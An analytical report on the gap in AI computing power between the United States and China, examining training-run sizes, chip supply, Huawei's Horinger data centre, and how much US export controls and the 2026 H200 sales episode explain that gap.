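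American developers disclose even less. Meta's disclosed figure for Llama 3.1 is almost 12 times DeepSeek-V3's but only five times Qwen2.5-72B's, so even a comparison of two disclosed runs depends heavily on which Chinese model is chosen. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a "speculative guesstimate" ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the additional training took comparatively little compute. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is more than 20 times the figure for Kimi K3, which came out a year later. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so it may not be a good guide to how much compute other American developers used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter and token counts needed for the same calculation for their 2026 models.

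### Nvidia chips and domestic chips

Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that China's leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, still relied mainly on Nvidia hardware. It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, which it could not legally import. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training.

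Both reports could be true, since "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, needs the most computation and requires chips to communicate constantly. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, which Ascend chips handle better than pre-training. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's reported fleet of 16,000 Ascends could have done much of V4's post-training, but that no public evidence shows it did the pre-training. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek faced more pressure than its rivals to prove that Chinese chips work, and this probably led to a failed run that delayed V4 by months.

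The best evidence for pre-training on domestic chips is LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan did not name its chips but said they had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's newer Ascends and suggests that Meituan used the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip. Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. That would mean each chip averaged about 68 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800. The estimate assumes the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed while running, the rate Huawei reported for an earlier run on about 6,000 Ascends. It also allows for time lost to failures, though Meituan has not disclosed how much there was.

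Shen (2026) wrote in June, in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. LongCat is not a clear counterexample, because third-party tests place it well below the leading models. It does show that a training run of 10^25 operations is feasible on Chinese hardware, though such a run needs more time or more chips than it would with Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to complete a run the size of Kimi K3's, compared with around five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s.

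### How fast the gap between runs has grown

Individual models are a poor basis for a trend, since one unusually large run can change the answer. Epoch AI instead compared groups of models in January 2025. It took every model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release, separately for developers with headquarters in China and for everyone else, then kept those that work with language. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. From late 2021 the Chinese group's training compute grew 2.9x a year, against 4.8x for the rest. Dividing the two rates gives the speed at which the gap widened:

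4.8 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 1.7x a year

Over three years, that would multiply the gap by about 4.5. The comparison is between China and the rest of the world, though American developers account for most of the largest runs.

The result depends on how Epoch AI fitted the trend lines. In its preferred fit, Chinese growth slows in October 2021, a year before the first chip controls. An alternative that scored better on one statistical test has a jump in April 2021, followed by growth of 3.5x a year. Choosing the fit by the same test also lowers the growth rate outside China, to 4.3x a year. Using only the largest model at any time, instead of the top ten, gives a third pair of rates.

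| Method | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Gap widens per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, preferred fit | 2.9x | 4.8x | 1.7x | 4.5x |
| Top ten, alternative fit | 3.5x | 4.3x | 1.2x | 1.9x |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x | 1.4x | 2.5x |

All three methods show a widening gap, but the one showing the slowest widening implies less than half the cumulative effect of the one showing the fastest. Missing data could also bias the estimates. Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese models may still be worse than its coverage of other models, and it inferred the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores. Leaving out those 11 hardly changed the result.

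Epoch AI calculated that Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level of the leading models elsewhere if their training runs grew 2.9x a year, or a year and a half at 3.5x a year. This implies that the training runs for those leading models were then about 8.4 times (2.9 squared) or 6.5 times (3.5 to the power of 1.5) as large as China's largest.

If the gap had kept widening at the study's rates, it would have reached between 9 and 18 by mid-2026. More recent evidence points to the lower part of that range but is not precise enough to rule out the rest. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so". It also guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in developers' total computing budgets had hardly changed. Those budgets are still very unequal. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese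 developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### What developers can use

Developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for their largest training runs, so their total accessible compute also matters. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, projects that at the end of 2026 the five leading American developers will have access to an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents (B300e) each, or roughly 3.4 million H100e. The five leading Chinese developers are projected to average 130,000 B300e, or roughly 325,000 H100e. The projected ratio is about 10, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

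The US has 11 times as much installed compute as China when chips are counted by location. The ratio falls to 8.1 when they are counted by user, because chips that Chinese companies rent in places like Malaysia then count as Chinese. If the American total is the same in both counts, rented chips raise the Chinese total by 36%. ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025 imply a larger increase, since they put rented capacity at more than half of what was installed in China.

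The ratio drops to 6.2 when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, because the chips available to Chinese companies, including the H20, are less far behind in memory than in arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 has about five times the raw computing speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. The 6.2 figure is a better guide to how many users each side can serve than to how large a model it can train.

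An average over five companies also hides large differences between them. ByteDance rents capacity abroad, including the Oracle cluster in Malaysia, so a count of chips located in China leaves out much of the computing power it can use. DeepSeek has depended more on hardware inside China. In a leaked talk with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said it had been allocated 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but estimates that large training runs would need eight or ten Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. For training, the allocation would then be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips that this figure omits, but its computing capacity still looks closer to that of a small developer than to the average of China's top five.

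A developer with access to that average amount of compute could do much larger training runs than any in the table. With 325,000 H100e running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it could repeat Kimi K3's pre-training in about two days. But no company would devote all its chips to one job, and Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a model's development compute. Each company decides how to divide its chips between training, research and customers, so a tenfold difference in access need not produce a tenfold difference in the largest run.

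### Comparing ratios from different years

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute seem at first to show a widening gap. The earliest ratio in the table below uses a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers that Epoch AI compiled from public information for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *US vs China*, a web page based on the same data, lists 850,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China as of March 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI chips had ended up since 2022. It put 72% of their computing power in the United States and about 10% in China.

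| Date | Quantity | US-to-China ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Installed compute in known clusters | 7.7 | Public information, covering 10–20% of world capacity |
| 2022 to October 2026 | Compute delivered to each country | About 7 | Customs records and Chinese production |
| End of 2026 | Installed compute | 11 | Pilz and Khan's projection |
| End of 2026 | Compute by user | 8.1 | Pilz and Khan's projection |
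| End of 2026 | Average access of the top five developers | 10 | Pilz and Khan's projection |

The two ratios, 7.7 and 11, suggest that the gap in installed compute grew by over 40% in less than two years. But the 2025 dataset missed at least four-fifths of the world's capacity, and it may not have missed the same share in both countries. Chinese owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide their clusters. The customs-based estimate gives a ratio of about 7 using data that extend well into 2026, but it adds up several years of deliveries, so it would be slow to reflect a recent change.

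Comparing the 2025 figure of 7.7 with the figure of 10 for developers' access would be worse, because the two differ both in date and in whether they cover countries or companies. The figures do support the rough conclusion that the United States has several times China's computing power, whichever way analysts count it. Measuring the change would require applying one method to both dates.

### How large a run Horinger could support

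Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its electrical capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it holds. They estimated that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

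Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so at 30% utilisation the total would be

(1.6 × 10^20) × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^26

This estimate is too high for most training, because the 910C does not natively support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses. At 16 bits the chips run at about half the speed, which reduces the total to 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If failures and restarts also limit productive time to between 40% and 75%, the range Cunningham used for LongCat, the total falls to between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^26. Even that would require Huawei to link chips in separate buildings. The largest operational building holds about half the site's capacity, so a run there could reach roughly 0.4 to 0.7 × 10^26 operations, still more than the estimate for Kimi K3.

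Horinger's hardware could therefore support a larger training run than that of any Chinese model in the table, if one developer had most of the hardware for three months. Huawei probably serves many customers there, so a developer may never get that much of it for that long.

Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. The first record holder on Epoch AI's list, a Google data centre, had almost the same capacity (80,000 H100e) two years earlier. The record has since doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that rate and Horinger grows as expected, the largest American site would then have about 35 times Horinger's capacity, up from 14 times now, though another Chinese site may have overtaken Horinger by that time.

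## How much of the gap the controls explain

The United States has six or seven times as much compute as China. Rough calculations from prices and market shares suggest that the controls account for a factor of 1.6 to 3 in that gap. American companies' larger spending accounts for most of the rest, though the controls probably also reduced Chinese spending. Nobody can observe how much compute Chinese developers would have had without the rules, and any estimate depends on which rules are removed. Without the rules introduced since October 2022, Chinese companies could have bought H100s, but SMIC would still have lacked the best lithography machines because the Netherlands had already blocked their sale under American pressure.

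### A slowdown that began before the rules

In Epoch AI's preferred fit, growth in Chinese training compute slowed in October 2021, a year before the first chip rule, so something else was already holding Chinese runs back. That rule also allowed H800 sales to China to continue until October 2023. At the fitted growth rates, the gap between the largest Chinese runs and the largest elsewhere grew about 2.7-fold from October 2021 to October 2023, and had grown about fivefold by January 2025.

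This doesn't show that the rules had no effect later. The fit uses a single growth rate from October 2021 onwards, so it can't show whether the causes of the slower growth changed after that. Chinese companies might have sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 if they had been able to buy any chip they wanted, and the fit can't show whether they would have. The October 2021 date is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's alternative fit has no slowdown in that month.

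Some American restrictions came before the slowdown. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, which ended production of Huawei's first Ascend training chip. But this probably had little effect on training runs. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

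### What the controls add to the price of compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. The same money therefore buys 1 ÷ 1.6, or 63%, as much. The group also cites public reports that American companies spent about four times as much on AI chips in 2025. Multiplying the two gives the gap in new computing power:

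4 (spending) × 1.6 (price) = 6.4

This is close to the fivefold gap in advanced chips that the group estimates for 2024. If the controls affected only the price, then without them American companies would still have bought four times as much computing power as Chinese companies.

The group doesn't show how it got 60%, but known prices allow a rough check. Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 for enough H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed, and one smuggler charged $50,000 per H100. Blablová and Rahman give the H100's original retail price as $44,000, so the premiums were about 82% and 14%. An estimate of 60% is reasonable for that period, although large American customers probably paid less than the retail price.

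The premium has probably risen since. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By then Beijing was also limiting imports, so we can't tell from prices how much of the scarcity US controls caused.

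Chinese developers describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Moonshot, which usually puts out a major release every six months, expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

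Companies have reasons to blame a foreign government for their delays, so their statements are better evidence of a chip shortage than of its cause. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the claim linking these delays to the American controls comes from an analyst at Counterpoint Research.

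The restrictions on chipmaking equipment may have held China back more than those on chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have bought its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019. With state support, it could then have become a close second to TSMC in advanced chips. Better tools would also have helped Chinese companies make high-bandwidth memory.

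This scenario is plausible but optimistic about SMIC. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and still trail TSMC, so the machines alone would not have been enough. The scenario also removes restrictions that began in 2018 and 2019, so it measures the effect of American policy as a whole rather than the effect of the rules since 2022 alone.

### One training run or a whole industry

Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more easily than any single training run. A country short of chips can still train a competitive model, but it will have fewer leading developers, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

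DeepSeek-V3 fits the first half of this argument. It was trained on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the number Nvidia sold to China. No limit on China's total supply could realistically have prevented a run that small. The case is also a poor test of the current controls, because the October 2022 rule allowed the H800. Heim calls that a specification error that "enabled DeepSeek's rise".

The evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek's chip shortage is mixed. After releasing its R1 model in January 2025, DeepSeek restricted access to its API. An AI Frontiers article presumes that the company had too few chips to meet demand, but also cites media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. If so, part of the shortage at DeepSeek and its competitors came from how China distributed its chips.

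A chip shortage constrains larger training runs more. The shortage hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, but it would be a serious obstacle to a run 150 times as large, about the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 operations). At 40% of peak speed, the average leading Chinese developer would need 45 days to complete such a run using all of its 325,000 H100e, or more than seven months using a fifth of them. The average leading American developer, with 3.4 million H100e, could complete it in about three weeks using a fifth of its chips.

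### How much is capital

Chinese companies also spend much less on computing. Chan's congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), attributes the gap to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $163 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's annual rate.

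McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks the main reason, rather than a lack of money, is that Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to fill them.

Recent orders support McGuire's view of the largest companies. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. At list price, the cards would cost over $35 billion, about two-thirds of Alibaba's three-year plan. These companies evidently have money for chips when they can get them. But startups such as Moonshot and Zhipu AI have raised far less from investors than their American rivals have, so they would probably have trailed even without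 the controls.

A second calculation allows for this effect on spending. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide and China about 10%, a ratio of about 7. If China had instead received 20–25%, and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the ratio would be between 2.4 and 3.2. The controls would then have widened the gap by a factor of about 2.3 to 3.

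That estimate is probably too high. American spending on AI grew so fast after 2022 that China's share would have fallen even without the controls, and much of Nvidia's revenue at the time came from sales of video game cards. Even if the estimate were right, the United States would have received more than twice as much computing power as China.

### The H200 as a test

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed US policy, announcing that it would let Nvidia sell the H200, essentially an H100 with faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. This gave an unusual chance to see what Chinese companies would buy with fewer American restrictions. From January 2026, the government considered licence applications individually and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

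McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China had roughly 1.8 to 2 million H100e installed at the end of 2025, so the sales would more than double its total.

Almost no H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that in January Beijing instructed agents to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. On 22 April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China and said the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. By July the United States had approved about ten buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number shipped was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to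 China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

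On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with those sales. Revenue of $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or Reuters' sources overstated the number. If there were 600,000 chips, Beijing was keeping out computing power equal to about a third of what was installed in China at the end of 2025.

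In 2026, China's own limits on the H200 mattered more than US limits. Chinese companies wanted the chip enough to buy it through intermediaries at triple the earlier price, but their government stopped them from importing it in bulk. US rules therefore do not explain all of China's shortfall in computing power that year.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 is weak evidence of what would have happened if the United States had never imposed controls. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and Beijing allowed it. Chan argues that the American restrictions led Chinese policymakers to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing may have refused the H200 partly because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply.

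Analysts also disagree about Beijing's motives. McGuire thought Beijing's 2025 block on the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Beijing then got access to a much better chip and still refused most deliveries, which counts against his reading, unless it was holding out for Nvidia's newest generation. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing wants to build demand for Chinese chips. The instruction to use Chinese chips for running models fits Feldgoise's explanation better.

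### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls created this determination and will eventually defeat their own purpose. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that they forced Chinese companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods. Chinese products made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

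Market share is a misleading measure here, because the controls kept the best foreign chips out of the market. Production is weaker than market share suggests. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, and McGuire found that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. According to Blablová and Rahman, fewer than half the chips that SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with about 90% at TSMC. SMIC therefore has to make at least 1.8 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of usable ones.

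A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can supply, and so far the second effect has been much larger. China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the controls. In 2014 the government set out its plan to lead the world in chips, and The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state support from that year through 2030.

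Supporters of looser rules hope that selling Nvidia chips to China will keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software, an argument the Asia Society sets out. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded in February that the H200 decision was not changing China's push for its own chips. Beijing's behaviour over the rest of the year supports that conclusion.

Chan makes a better case that scarcity encouraged efficiency. Chinese developers have put great effort into mixture-of-experts models and into storing numbers in fewer bits. However, they publish many of these methods, so American developers can use them too, and a method that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow a tenfold compute gap.

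### Why models trail by months and compute by a factor of ten

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. That is less than the difference in computing power would suggest. The largest training runs outside China grew about 4.8x a year, and at that rate a developer with a tenth of the computing power would be behind by

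12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(4.8) ≈ 18 months

A seven-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 2.5 times, so Chinese developers must be making up for another factor of about four in some other way.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways Chinese developers could make up for having less compute. They could invent better methods, but American laboratories pay much higher salaries and have more compute for testing ideas. They could copy American methods, but American laboratories can copy theirs too, and a new training run takes months. The most promising approach is distillation, which means training on text that American models produce. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models this way. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less, which agrees with the calculation above.

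A small lag doesn't show whether the controls worked. Without them, the lag might have been even smaller, or Chinese models might have led. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no baseline from before the controls. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a developer can serve or how many experiments it can run, which is where Heim expects most of the damage.

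If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it may be even harder to tell how much of the change came from the chip rules. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that American developers began to crack down on distillation at about the same time as the US government restricted overseas chip rental. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months and names both causes.

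### What the policy institutes disagree about

Researchers at the main policy institutes agree that the controls have reduced China's computing power. They differ mostly on what the controls should achieve. McGuire, at CFR, judges them by how many chips China can make and concludes that they are working. Heim, in an article for RAND, thinks China will probably have equally good models and that the American advantage lies in the capacity to use AI throughout the economy. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), an earlier RAND commentary, also rejects the view that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls have backfired.

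James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that the controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI despite smuggling. He expects China to remain a fast follower. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, but each new level requires more than the last, so a country with fewer chips can keep catching up without taking the lead.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that China's total chip supply matters less than whether it can gather enough chips for one developer. It expected China to match the largest American clusters for some years, then fall short once a single model requires millions of chips. That forecast was too optimistic about China's near-term supply. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, but ChinaTalk later counted 237,000. Huawei's Horinger campus has only 7% of the capacity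 of the largest American site.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the most sceptical source, argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smuggling is widespread and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Its main example of failure is DeepSeek's release of a strong model despite them. Heim doesn't consider that release a failure, because he never expected the controls to prevent individual models.
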